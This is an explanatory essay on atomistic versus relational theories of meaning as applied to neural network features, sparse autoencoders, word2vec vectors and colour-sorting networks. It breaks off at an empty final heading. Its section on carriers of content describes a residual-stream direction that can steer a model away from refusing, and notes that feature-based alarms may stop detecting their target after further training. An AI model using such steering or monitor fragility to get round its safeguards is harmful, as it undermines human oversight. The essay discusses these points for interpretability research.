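# Relational and Atomistic Accounts of Meaning in Neural Network Features

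## Directions, relations and three questions about meaning

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the inside of a trained neural network to find out how it produces its outputs. Much of the work involves finding *features*, which are components of the network's internal activity that an analyst isolates, measures and labels. One feature might be labeled as representing references to salt, and another legal citations. Atomistic and relational accounts of meaning differ on what justifies a feature's label. On an atomistic account, a feature has its meaning independently of the network's other features, while on a relational account its meaning depends at least partly on its relations to the network's other states. Philosophers of language debated this question about words and concepts well before anyone raised it about language models, and most of the vocabulary comes from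 them.

### Activation vectors and directions

A language model turns each word or word fragment of its input into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers that each change it. The list that a layer produces for a given input is an *activation vector*. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, several thousand numbers specify a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, where lengths and angles work the same way.

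A *direction* is a line through that space, specified by a vector of length 1. The dot product of this vector and an activation vector measures how far the activation vector extends along the direction. It is calculated by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results.

Suppose an analyst has labelled three directions in a toy layer with only two units, calling a = (1, 0) "salt", b = (0, 1) "roofs" and c = (0.6, 0.8) "air conditioning". The numbers are invented, but *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) lists these labels from a small Google model. If the layer produces the activation vector (3, 4), the reading is 3 along a, 4 along b, and 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 along c.

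The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that models represent concepts as directions whose strength a dot product can measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), separates two versions. According to the strong version, all concepts are best represented linearly, and an activation vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. According to the weak version, this holds for only some concepts. Considerable evidence supports the weak version, since simple linear readouts work for many concepts and adding a direction often changes a model's behaviour in the expected way. The strong version has known counterexamples, including features that occupy several dimensions or combine nonlinearly. The survey concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

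The toy layer has three features and two dimensions, so its directions cannot all be perpendicular. Storing more features than a space has dimensions is called *superposition*, and it can make features interfere with each other. Suppose the input concerns only air conditioning, at strength 5. The activation vector is then 5c, which is (3, 4), and the dot products along "salt" and "roofs" are 3 and 4 although neither subject is present. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so this interference can be much smaller.

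Superposition would also explain why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated things. For example, the first unit of the toy layer responds to salt and to air conditioning. But superposition in large models remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can have such mixed responses even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. No operation there treats one coordinate differently from the rest, so an engineer could rotate the whole space, rotate the weights that read from it and write to it to match, and leave the computation unchanged. The pair (0.6, 0.8) therefore identifies a direction only in combination with those weights. This dependence concerns how we write a direction down, so an atomist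 can accept it without abandoning any part of the atomistic account, even though it can look like support for the relational one.

### Finding directions and testing them

Analysts rarely know in advance which directions to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an auxiliary network that learns a large set of them, its *dictionary*, from examples of a model's activation vectors. For each activation vector x it computes a coefficient zᵢ for every direction dᵢ in the dictionary and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

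x ≈ Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts the directions and the rule for computing coefficients so as to make the following quantity small:

‖x − Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total size of the coefficients, weighted by λ, and keeps most of the zᵢ at zero. Grindrod explains that without this penalty, a network this wide could simply copy its input, and nobody would learn anything from it. After training, researchers commonly have another language model read the passages on which a direction has high coefficients and write a label for it.

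In the toy layer, (3, 4) equals both 3a + 4b and 5c. Both reconstructions are exact, but the coefficients add up to 7 in the first and 5 in the second, so the second has the lower penalty. A dictionary that contains all three directions will therefore tend to describe this input as air conditioning. Without c, the same activation vector becomes a mixture of salt and roofs. How strongly an element is active thus depends on which other elements are in the dictionary, but this does not establish whether its meaning also depends on them.

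Researchers in this field also often use probes and steering. A *probe* is a simple model trained to predict some property of the input from activation vectors, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. *Steering* means changing the activation vectors while the network runs, usually by adding a direction, to see how this affects the output.

The word "feature" has no settled use. It may refer to a neuron, a direction, an element of an SAE's dictionary, or a node in a circuit (a part of the network's computation, drawn as a graph, that produces some behaviour). Formal definitions also differ. Barez and colleagues require that a feature both predict a concept and causally affect its expression. *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as any subspace of the activation space, which includes mostly subspaces nobody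 could label. Whether a given feature means anything is left to experiment.

A deeper confusion concerns the word "feature" itself. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post by a philosopher who works on minds and brains, collects passages from two founding papers of the field in which "feature" sometimes means a thing inside the network, connected by weights to other such things, and sometimes a thing in the picture, such as a dog's snout. The post proposes an old distinction from the philosophy of cognitive science as a remedy. The *content* of a representation is what it represents, and the *vehicle* is the physical or mathematical item that carries the content. A line on a map is a vehicle, and the river is its content. The direction c is a vehicle, and air conditioning is its content if the label is right.

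### Atomism, decomposition and holism

In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, Fodor and Lepore sort philosophers' accounts of where words get their meaning into two families. In the first, meaning "supervenes on the expression's relation to things in the world", so expressions can't differ in meaning without differing in that relation. On this view, "dog" means dog because of some link between the word and the animals. In the second, meaning depends on the expression's role in a language, an idea with roots in Saussure's linguistics. Knowing what "dog" means then includes knowing that it excludes "cat" and goes together with "animal". Fodor and Lepore point out that, on this second view, English could have no word meaning what "dog" means if it had no words meaning what "cat" and "animal" mean.

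*Atomism* denies that consequence. In the formulation that Grindrod takes from Fodor and Lepore's 1992 book on holism, each meaningful unit has its meaning independently of all the others, and could have it even if none of the others meant anything. In *Reflexions sobre l'holisme*, LePore (1996; the same Lepore, under another spelling) offers a test, on which a property is atomic if one thing could have it even if nothing else did. Being a rock is atomic, since a world could contain just one rock, but being a sibling requires someone else who is also a sibling. Meaning passes the test if there could be a mind with only one thought or, for present purposes, a network with only one meaningful direction. Atomists hold that this is possible in principle.

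Atomists also explain meaning through relations. Fodor's theory, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* calls "informational atomism", gives concepts their content through relations to things in the environment. Roughly, the concept COW means cow because cows cause it, and anything else that causes it, such as a horse on a dark night, does so only because cows do. Yen (2017), in *Non-holistic Meaning Anatomism and the No-Principled-Basis Consideration*, distinguishes outward relations, from an expression to something outside the language, from inward relations, from one expression to another. Atomists hold that only outward relations fix meaning. A *relational account*, as the term is used in this debate, holds that inward relations help fix it, and may allow that outward ones do too.

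The outward account works best for words like "cow". It has trouble with "unless" and "of", which have no obvious cause in the environment, and with pairs such as "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star", which both refer to Venus but differ in meaning.

Relational accounts vary in how many inward relations they count. In the modest kind, molecularism, an item's meaning depends on only a few other meanings. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* illustrates this with the suggestion that "chase" means "try to catch". In the strong kind, *holism*, an item's meaning depends on its relations to all or most of the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), this means that a change in the meaning of any one term changes the meanings of all the rest.

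Fodor and Lepore argued that the modest position is unstable. Once some inward relations help to fix a word's meaning, and once no principled line divides the relations that do from those that do not, nothing stops the remainder from counting as well. Holism then has a steep price. Two people who differ over a single belief never mean the same by any of their words. (Carried over to networks, every step of further training would change the meaning of every feature.)

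Yen reports the usual reply, which is that the lack of an agreed criterion for the line does not show that there is no line. Yen accepts this but thinks that anyone who stops short of holism still needs a reason for stopping where they do. LePore finds the molecular position fairly reasonable at first sight and atomism hard to believe, because atomism would allow someone to have the concept of DNA and no other concept from biology. In a neural network, the strength of each connection can be measured, so a molecularist could draw the line at some threshold of strength. It is less clear whether such a threshold would count as principled.

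A third position is the *decompositional view*, on which most meanings are built from basic ones, as "bachelor" might be built from "unmarried" and "man". The view leaves open how the basic ones get their meaning, so an atomist about them can accept it. Grindrod notes that a holist can also accept it, provided that every word bears some relation to every basic meaning.

The sparse autoencoder's formula, which treats each activation vector as a sum of labelled directions, seems to fit the decompositional view but doesn't establish that the meaning of "king" is a sum of *royal*, *masculine* and *leader*, each to some degree. Grindrod argues convincingly that the parts that add up to a vehicle of meaning, such as a vector or a printed word, need not be parts of its content. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten columns, many of the strips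 would be duplicates, and a stock of strips could rebuild many different words, but no strip would be part of any word's meaning.

The elements of a dictionary are often interpretable, but they do not look much like basic meanings. Grindrod examined the word "growing" in the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, using a dictionary that Anthropic's researchers had made for a very small language model. Four elements were noticeably active. The strongest, at 45% of its maximum, responds to forms of the word "grow". The others respond to words ending in "-ing", to words that precede "me" or "myself", and to verbs that take body parts. We can learn something about the word's role in the sentence from these elements, but as an analysis of what "growing" means, the list comes close to "growing means grow". Grindrod deliberately chose a clean example. Usually more elements are active, and some are hard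 to interpret at all.

Grindrod also observes that a flat list of labelled directions, which doesn't state how they relate, suggests atomism more than decomposition. He still defends holism, because features, like words, lie close together when they are similar in meaning. The same dictionary has therefore been taken as support for all three views. The reconstruction formula is compatible with each of them, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

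### Similarity and role

"Relations to other states" can mean two different things. Relations of similarity are distances and angles, which determine which directions are neighbours and how near they are. Relations of role concern what leads to a state, what the state leads to, and how it combines with others. Conceptual role semantics holds that meaning consists in these relations of role. Both kinds of relation have advocates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an October 2026 revision of its entry, lists theories based on the distribution of words in text, a kind people associate with language models, as one route to holism, alongside older theories based on inference.

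Similarity is symmetric, so "dog" is exactly as close to "animal" as "animal" is to "dog", but the inference from "dog" to "animal" does not hold in reverse. Similarity also does not justify inference. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, observe that dogs are similar to cats although it is not even roughly true that dogs are cats. They object more generally that things are always similar in some respect, and that the respect can matter a great deal. For example, a landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to the same landscape without one.

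The toy layer shows the same gap in a network. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which for vectors of length 1 is their dot product. "Roofs" and "air conditioning" are close neighbours, with a cosine of 0.8, while "roofs" and "salt", at 0, are perpendicular. Suppose a unit in the next layer applies the weights (0.8, −0.6) to the activation vector. An activation along "roofs" lowers that unit's input, but one along "air conditioning" contributes 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6, which is zero. Close neighbours can thus have different effects, which a table of distances does not show. An analyst can compute such a table from stored activation vectors alone, but has to examine the weights or intervene while the model runs to establish a direction's role.

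Anyone arguing for the relational view therefore needs to specify which relations they mean. Evidence that two models share a pattern of distances is not by itself evidence that their features have the same function.

### Carrier, ground and unit

Much of the disagreement over features becomes easier to handle once three questions are kept apart.

1. What carries a content? This asks for the vehicle, which might be a neuron, a direction, a curved surface in activation space or a pattern spread over several layers.

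2. What fixes the content? The candidates are outward relations to the input or the world, distances to other states, causal role, or some mixture of these.

3. Which unit should an analyst describe and intervene on? This is a practical matter, and the answer may vary with the purpose.

The answers to these questions need not agree. In *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism*, Jackman argues that, for language, what a word means is a separate question from what makes it mean that, and that a philosopher can be an atomist about the first and a holist about the second. Jackman's example is Donald Davidson. On Davidson's view, the word "cow" simply applies to cows, but it does so because that assignment, together with the assignments for every other word, makes as many of the speaker's beliefs true as possible.

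This also considerably weakens the charge that holism makes meaning unstable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* gives the example of someone who stops believing that a favourite mug is in the kitchen and now believes it is in the study. The total set of beliefs that fixes the meaning of "mug" has changed, but the word still applies to the same objects. Similarly, a student's final grade depends on every exam and quiz but can stay the same when any one of those results changes. How far this helps with neural networks depends on whether their features have similarly robust contents, which is an empirical question.

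In language models, researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request. The carrier therefore looks fully local, which fits an atomistic answer to the first question.

The second and harder question is why the direction should be labelled "refusal" and not, say, "harmful request". A natural, relational answer is that the later layers turn activity along the direction into a refusal, and that the same direction would not merit the label in a network with different later layers. An atomist may respond that declining a request is outward behaviour, so the relation that matters is between the direction and something outside the network, and the later layers merely connect the two. The dispute is then about whether the states between the direction and the behaviour need contents of their own for the direction to have its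 content.

The third question has a different answer again. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only structure that represents it, since refusal may involve several layers and components. The direction offers an easy way to make a model decline more often, but explaining why a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) succeeded probably requires studying a larger unit than the direction.

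The kind of evidence also matters, and Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show how claims can go beyond what the results support. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activation vectors, the information can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not compute refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and refusal. An intervention that changes the refusal rate shows a causal effect under the test conditions, but the model may have other mechanisms for refusing, and the effect may not hold up against new jailbreaks.

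The choice between the accounts matters to anyone who monitors or edits a model by its features. If relations determine what a direction means, further training could change what an alarm attached to that direction detects by changing the layers that read it, even if the direction itself stays the same. Deleting one feature could also change what others mean. If atomism is right, the label stays correct as long as the direction's link to its external cause is intact, so that link is the thing to check.

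## Word vectors and meaning as difference from other words

The idea that a word's meaning lies in its differences from other words goes back to Ferdinand de Saussure's *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), which two colleagues compiled after his death. Much of the book's argument also applies to the vectors that represent words in a neural network.

### Signification and value

Saussure rejects the view that a language is a list of names for things. A linguistic sign joins a concept, the *signified*, to a sound-image, the *signifier*, and nothing about the concept makes one sound more suitable than another. The concept of an ox, for example, is joined to *bœuf* in French and *Ochs* in German. The link between the two halves of a sign is its *signification*, but a sign also has a *value*, which depends on the other signs in the language. Saussure compares this to money. To know what a five-franc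 coin is worth, one has to know both how much bread it buys and how it compares with a one-franc coin.

French *mouton* and English *sheep* can have the same signification, since both can stand for the animal. Their values differ because English has a second word, *mutton*, for the meat. If French lost the verb *redouter* (to dread), verbs such as *craindre* (to fear) would take on its content. Saussure concludes that in language there are "only differences without positive terms". He applies this only to sounds and concepts taken separately, and calls their combination, the whole sign, a positive fact.

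An atomist can accept Saussure's examples but resist his conclusion. *Mouton* applies to live animals and to meat, while *sheep* applies only to live animals, so the two words already differ in how they relate to the world. The existence of the word *mutton* may explain why *sheep* has the narrower use without being part of what *sheep* means. Saussure shows convincingly that neighbouring words influence each other, but he does not show whether this influence is part of a word's meaning or only a cause of it.

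### From company to vectors

In the 1950s, linguists including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth made the idea measurable. Their *distributional hypothesis* holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Harris belonged to the American branch of structuralism, the tradition that studies a language as a system of relations. But the link between structuralism and the hypothesis isn't simple. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) note in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* that one strand of Harris's work treats meaning as not a proper subject for linguistics.

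The simplest way to apply the hypothesis is to count how often words occur near each other. In a toy example from Grindrod and colleagues, "dog" occurs near "paws" 50 times, near "bark" 77 times and near "wing" 3 times. The corresponding counts are 48, 4 and 2 for "cat", and 0, 10 and 47 for "bird". Each word's three counts form a vector. The cosine similarity is 0.61 for "dog" and "cat", 0.21 for "dog" and "bird", and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird".

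Saussure distinguished two kinds of relation between words. *Syntagmatic* relations hold between words that occur together, such as "dog" and "bark". *Associative* relations hold between words that have something in common and are linked in memory, such as "dog" and "cat". A count model records syntagmatic relations and derives associative ones from them.

*Word2vec*, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, replaces counting with prediction. *Word Embeddings* (Rettenmeier, 2020) describes one common variant. Each word has two vectors, often of 300 numbers each. One is used when the word is the target, and the other when it is context for another word. The program goes through the text and pairs each target word with its neighbors, typically the five words on either side. For each pair, it adjusts the target vector and the context vector to raise their dot product. It also draws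 k "noise" words at random and lowers the dot products of their context vectors with the target vector. After training, the program keeps only the target vectors as the words' representations.

In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out what this procedure approximates. Let x be the dot product for a target word w and a context word c. Over the whole text, the pair contributes the following to the quantity that training maximizes:

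#(w,c) log σ(x) + k #(w) P(c) log σ(−x)

Here #(w,c) is how often the pair occurs, #(w) is how many pairs have w as their target, P(c) is c's share of all context words, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = log [P(w,c) / (P(w)P(c))] − log k

The first term is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the two words, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance. Suppose one target word in 1,000 is "dog" and one context word in 10,000 is "bark". By chance, the two would occur together in one of every 10 million pairs. If they actually occur together in one of every 100,000, which is 100 times as often, their PMI is about 4.6, and with k = 5 the ideal dot product is about 3.0.

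Word2vec thus implicitly *factorizes* a table of PMI values, all lowered by the same constant, into two much smaller tables that multiply to give the original. The match is only approximate, because with 200,000 words the original table has 40 billion cells and the vectors contain only 120 million numbers. The formula also assumes that the program draws noise words in proportion to their frequency, but word2vec raises the frequencies to the power 3/4, which gives rare words a larger share.

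This result shows how little information training uses. Every cell in the table describes how one word occurs with another, and none describes the things the words refer to, such as dogs.

### Rotating the space

Suppose training has produced two-dimensional vectors for three words. Rotating the whole space by about 53 degrees replaces each vector (x, y) with (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y).

| Word | Before | After |
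|---|---|---|
| dog | (10, 10) | (−2, 14) |
| cat | (10, 5) | (2, 11) |
| bird | (−5, 10) | (−11, 2) |

All six coordinates have changed. The dot product of "dog" and "cat" was 10 × 10 + 10 × 5 = 150, and it is now −2 × 2 + 14 × 11 = 150. The dot products of "dog" and "bird" (50) and of "cat" and "bird" (0) also stay the same, as do the lengths of the vectors, the cosines and the straight-line distances. (Grindrod and colleagues add city-block distance, the sum of the differences along each axis, to the list of things that rotation preserves. This is a slip: between "dog" and "cat" it goes from 5 to 7.)

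As with the residual stream, rotating the word vectors changes no predictions if the context vectors are rotated to match, so the training objective favours no orientation. Rettenmeier found that each training run produced a randomly oriented space. A label that fits the first coordinate in one run would therefore be wrong in the next.

Directions, however, rotate along with the points. Suppose an analyst has labelled the direction (1, 0) "pet", and the readings along it are 10 for "dog", 10 for "cat" and −5 for "bird". The rotation turns this direction into (0.6, 0.8), and the readings along it do not change. The example therefore counts against giving meanings to axes, but not against labelling directions, because the rotation preserves the readings along them just as it preserves the distances between points.

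Other changes besides rotation also leave the predictions unchanged. In word2vec's objective, the target and context vectors appear only through their dot products, so a matching change to the context vectors can undo any invertible linear change to the target vectors, as Carrington, Bharath and Preston point out in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019). For example, if we double the first coordinate of every target vector and halve the first coordinate of every context vector, a context vector of (2, 1) becomes (1, 1), and its dot products with "dog", "cat" and "bird" are still 30, 25 and 0. But "cat" and "bird", which were perpendicular, now have a cosine of about −0.5.

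In Saussure's terms, the objective determines the syntagmatic relations between words and contexts but not the associative relations between words, which are the ones people usually read off the vectors. This is awkward for a relational account based on distances, and somewhat awkward for directions as well. If the word vectors are stretched by a factor of two along the "pet" axis, the analyst can recover the old "pet" readings by using (0.5, 0) in place of (1, 0), but differences between words along that axis have doubled. The stretch changes the direction for reading a property and the direction for adding it differently, so in general they no longer line up.

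The training objective does not fix the distances between word vectors, but in practice they seem to vary little between runs. Rettenmeier trained word2vec 128 times on shuffled copies of the English Wikipedia, and the cosine of "cat" and "dog" stayed close to 0.68. Presumably the way training starts and proceeds keeps the distances similar. A comparison can also avoid distances and come closer to comparing words' roles than their similarities. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) does this by comparing the co-occurrence probabilities that sets of vectors predict, which stay the same under any invertible change.

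### King, queen and the gender direction

In 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result very close to the vector for "queen". The same step works for other pairs, such as "uncle" and "aunt". Grindrod describes this as evidence of a kind of gender direction. An atomist can take that description literally and say that woman − man is a direction that carries gender, whichever word one adds it to. Rearranging the equation gives queen − king ≈ woman − man, which describes a difference that recurs between pairs of words. Grindrod and colleagues count this in favour of their relational view. No measurement could decide between the two readings, because the direction and the difference are the same vector.

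Levy and Goldberg's result suggests why the difference recurs. Subtracting the formula for one word from the formula for another cancels log k and the overall frequency of the context word, and leaves

(woman − man) · c ≈ log [P(c | woman) / P(c | man)]

The difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" represents how many times more likely each context word becomes when "woman" replaces "man". The analogy "man is to woman as king is to queen" works to the extent that replacing "king" with "queen" changes the likelihoods of the same context words, such as "she" and "her", by the same factors.

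A direction in the vector space carries a meaning, but a pattern of differences in how words are used seems to determine what that meaning is. The pair "man" and "woman" would not isolate gender by itself, because the two words also differ in other ways (for example, "man" can mean humanity). Only a difference that recurs across many pairs isolates it. An atomist may reply that the pairs help researchers find the direction but don't make it a gender direction. This is a fair reply, but if the model was trained only on text, the atomist still has to say which relation to something outside the model makes it one.

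The analogy test is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Software for the test normally excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. Without this rule, the nearest word is often "king", because the step from "man" to "woman" is short and adding it to "king" gives a point still close to "king". A correct answer may therefore show little more than that "queen" is a close neighbour of "king".

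Scores also vary between runs. Rettenmeier trained fastText, a method that builds word vectors from vectors for word fragments, 128 times in each of seven languages. The scores ranged from 73.7 to 74.8 in English but from 38.6 to 47.4 in Finnish, and Rettenmeier found no earlier work that reported results from more than one run. Stretching the space can change which word is nearest, so Carrington and colleagues suspect that some of one method's apparent advantage over another comes from an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions.

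A large vocabulary also makes striking results easy to find. Grindrod and colleagues trained word2vec on twentieth-century novels and obtained shirt − arms + legs = trousers, coffee − gray + grey = tea, and guitar − briefcase + desk = piano. The first two make sense, but few people would infer from the third that the model has a briefcase-to-desk direction.

### A network of neighbours

On the *differential view* that Grindrod and colleagues defend, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, above all its nearest neighbours, rather than in its coordinates. A vector space is one way to record these relations, and spaces with different numbers of dimensions can record the same ones. If a word has the same 100 nearest neighbours in two spaces, that is a reason to think both represent it similarly. Some researchers already compare neighbours in this way. To study how words change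 over time, William Hamilton and colleagues aligned spaces from different periods, then tested them by checking whether the neighbours of "awful" shifted from "awe-inspiring" towards "terrible".

The differential view responds partly to Fodor and Lepore's doubts about similarity of meaning and partly to the charge that holism makes meanings unstable. In a post for the University of Reading, Grindrod illustrates the charge with the arrival of "Brexit" in English, which had no noticeable effect on the meaning of "kettle". On the differential view, even "kettle" may have changed very slightly, but such changes usually leave a word's neighbours in place.

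Grindrod and colleagues tested how a count model of Gertrude Stein's *The Making of Americans*, a novel of 522,000 words, changed when they added a Hemingway story of under 1,500 words. The cosines between "know" and its nearest neighbours changed by about 0.0005 or less, and the ten nearest words stayed in the same order. "Glass", which Stein uses twice and Hemingway five times in a story set in a café, lost "chandeliers" and "prisms" as neighbours and gained "saucer" and "waiter". They regard this sensitivity as an advantage because the word is used differently in the enlarged text.

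They also trained word2vec on 143 million words of Wikipedia, and then again with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy added. "Can" kept the same ten neighbours. "Atomism", which occurs 9 times in the Wikipedia sample and 662 times in the encyclopedia, kept seven of its ten and gained "stoics", "metaphysics" and "common-sense". They acknowledge that word2vec's random elements would have produced some differences even without the new text. One run of each kind is not enough to separate the two effects.

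### Same text, different neighbours

A cleaner test is to keep the text fixed and change only the random seed, the number that determines the starting vectors and the random draws during training. Each word's use is then the same in every run, so on the differential view its neighbours should be largely the same too.

With little training text, this expectation often fails. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec three times on about 28,000 sentences from the arts coverage of the New York Times. On average, two runs shared only four of the ten nearest neighbours of "international". The nearest neighbour was "metropolitan" in one run, "ballet" in another and "national" in the third.

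Small changes to the text can have even larger effects. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) resampled the documents before each run, so that some dropped out and others appeared more than once. In opinions from a US federal appeals court, the neighbours of "pregnancy" began with "viability", "pregnancies" and "abortion" in one run and included "incarceration" and "birthday" in another. No word appeared in all seven lists they print. Someone who trained only one model could draw quite different conclusions about how these judges think of pregnancy, depending on the run.

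Training on more text reduces this instability but does not remove it. Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, used four collections of 41 to 49 million words. Even after 30 passes through the text, runs of word2vec that differed only in their seed had less than 60% overlap in neighbours, as did runs of GloVe, a related method. The overlap for fastText was around 90%. Some of this stability may come from spelling rather than from how people use the words, since fastText uses spelling, which is the same in every run. They also found that overlap fell when they compared a space of 100 dimensions with larger or smaller ones. Spaces of different dimensions can record the same neighbours, as proponents of the differential view claim, but trained spaces tend to record somewhat different ones.

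Rettenmeier gives a good reason to think that much of the apparent difference between training runs comes from measuring it with lists of nearest neighbours. Two runs of word2vec on the English Wikipedia shared eight of the top ten neighbours of "momentum" and eleven of the top fifteen. Averaged over 32 runs, the fifth-nearest word has a cosine of 0.584 and the tenth-nearest 0.567, while the cosine for a given word typically varies by about 0.01 from run to run. Because so many words have nearly the same cosine, tiny changes are enough to reorder the list.

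To check this explanation, Rettenmeier calculated how often each word would keep its nearest neighbour if all cosines varied by the same amount. The correlation between the calculated and observed figures was at least 0.968 in all seven languages and for all three methods. The overlap between neighbour lists thus mostly measures how crowded a word's surroundings are, and is a poor measure of how far its relations have shifted.

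This defends the differential view against the most damaging evidence, at least for large collections of text, but it also means that a list of neighbours is a poor way to state the view. A full table of cosines would be better and, like the list, allows comparisons between spaces of different dimensions. Since no two runs produce exactly the same table, sameness of meaning becomes a matter of degree. Grindrod and colleagues are willing to accept this for human speakers too. In their example, someone who says yes to peas and is then faced with marrowfat peas discovers a small difference in meaning that would usually go unnoticed.

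### Structuralist readings and their critics

Juan Luis Gastaldi's *Why Can Computers Understand Natural Language?* (2021) traces the principles behind word vectors through Harris back to Saussure and the Danish linguist Louis Hjelmslev. Gastaldi contrasts this structuralist account with the more common explanation that word vectors work because a word's meaning is its use.

Grindrod and colleagues mention but set aside two objections to any view that a word's distribution determines its meaning. The first, which they associate with Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, is that something other than distribution determines meaning, and these models only simulate some of meaning's effects. The second is that meaning may explain distribution. Perhaps "dog" occurs near "bark" because of what the two words mean, in which case training recovers traces of meanings that already existed. An atomist who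 holds this second view can accept every result about word vectors, including their usefulness.

The models may also not fit Saussure's theory well. A word vector can be compared with other word vectors, as a five-franc coin can be compared with a one-franc coin, but it is not obvious what corresponds to the bread that the coin can buy. A structuralist might answer that the bread stands for a concept rather than a thing in the world, and that Saussure thought a concept was nothing until its relations to other concepts gave it a value.

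The case of *mutton* is harder to accommodate. Deleting "mutton" from a trained model's vocabulary would leave the vector for "sheep" unchanged. Moving that vector towards *mouton* would require retraining the model on text in which people also use "sheep" for the meat. If a word's meaning depends on its present neighbours, the deletion slightly changes what "sheep" means in the model. If other words matter only through their effect on how people use "sheep", the deletion doesn't change its meaning, and an atomist can treat *mutton* as part of the history of "sheep".

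## Colour-sorting networks and whether two networks can share a concept

Two runs of word2vec are easy to compare because every point in both spaces is labelled with a word. Two brains, or two networks built differently, may differ in their number of units and the kind of input they receive, so it is less clear how to compare them. In the 1990s, philosophers argued over whether such systems could share any concepts if a concept is a position in a space. One reply was an experiment on networks that sort colours, and neuroscientists now use a version of its method to compare brains with AI models.

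### Concepts as positions

In the 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that the brain represents things by patterns of activity across its neurons. Each pattern is a position in a space with one dimension per neuron, and concepts with similar meanings occupy nearby positions. Fodor and Lepore called this view *state-space semantics*.

Churchland illustrated the view with faces. In a simplified three-dimensional space, a face's position along one dimension might represent the width of its nose. Churchland thought the real space probably has at least twenty dimensions. The view fits several findings from psychology, including that different people judge similarity in much the same way and that people recognize a word faster just after seeing a related one.

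In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), Fodor and Lepore asked when two people have the same space. The two spaces must have the same number of dimensions, and those dimensions must stand for the same properties. But dimensions that stand for the same property have the same meaning, so the theory assumes the sameness of meaning between people that it set out to explain. If nobody's space exactly matches anybody else's, no two people share a concept. Fodor and Lepore thought this would rule out communication, language learning and scientific progress.

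Fodor and Lepore also asked where the dimensions get their meanings. Locating each dimension in some further space only postpones the question. By 1999, they understood Churchland to hold that a dimension for redness has its meaning because of causal links with red things. They asked why the concept DOG shouldn't then have its meaning because of causal links with dogs. If it did, positions in the space would not be needed to explain meaning, and the argument would lead to Fodor's own atomism.

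### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, accepted that a representation's meaning depends on its relations to the others in the same space, but argued that it is still possible to tell whether two spaces contain similar relations. If closeness captures meaning, they argued, then points in two different spaces represent the same thing when they have the same distances to the other points in their own spaces. This comparison doesn't require the dimensions to match or anyone to know what they stand for.

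Their method starts by giving both networks the same stimuli and recording the activation vector that each stimulus produces in the *hidden units*, which lie between the input and the output. The next step is to measure, within each network, the straight-line distance between every pair of vectors. For m stimuli there are m(m − 1)/2 distances. The last step is to calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances:

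r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the distances between the same pair of stimuli in the two networks, and ā and b̄ are the averages. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging either space leaves r unchanged.

Two invented networks each represent four colour samples. Network A has two hidden units and places red at (0, 0), yellow at (3, 0), green at (3, 4) and blue at (0, 4). Network B has three hidden units and places the same colours, in the same order, at (0, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0), (0, 6, 8) and (6, 0, 8).

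| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| red, yellow | 3 | 6 |
| red, green | 5 | 10 |
| red, blue | 4 | 10 |
| yellow, green | 4 | 8 |
| yellow, blue | 5 | 11.7 |
| green, blue | 3 | 8.5 |

The averages are 4 and about 9.0. The numerator is 7.2 and the denominator is 8.8, so r is about 0.82. If B had placed blue at (0, 0, 8), every distance in B would be double the corresponding distance in A, and r would be 1.

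The calculation depends on knowing which stimulus produced each vector. In network A, swapping red with yellow and green with blue leaves all six distances unchanged, so we could not identify the red corner of the rectangle from the distances alone. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem by labelling each point with the sample that caused it. These labels rely on a relation to something outside the network, as atomist accounts do, so the method does not show that distances could fix content by themselves.

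### Four ways to encode a colour

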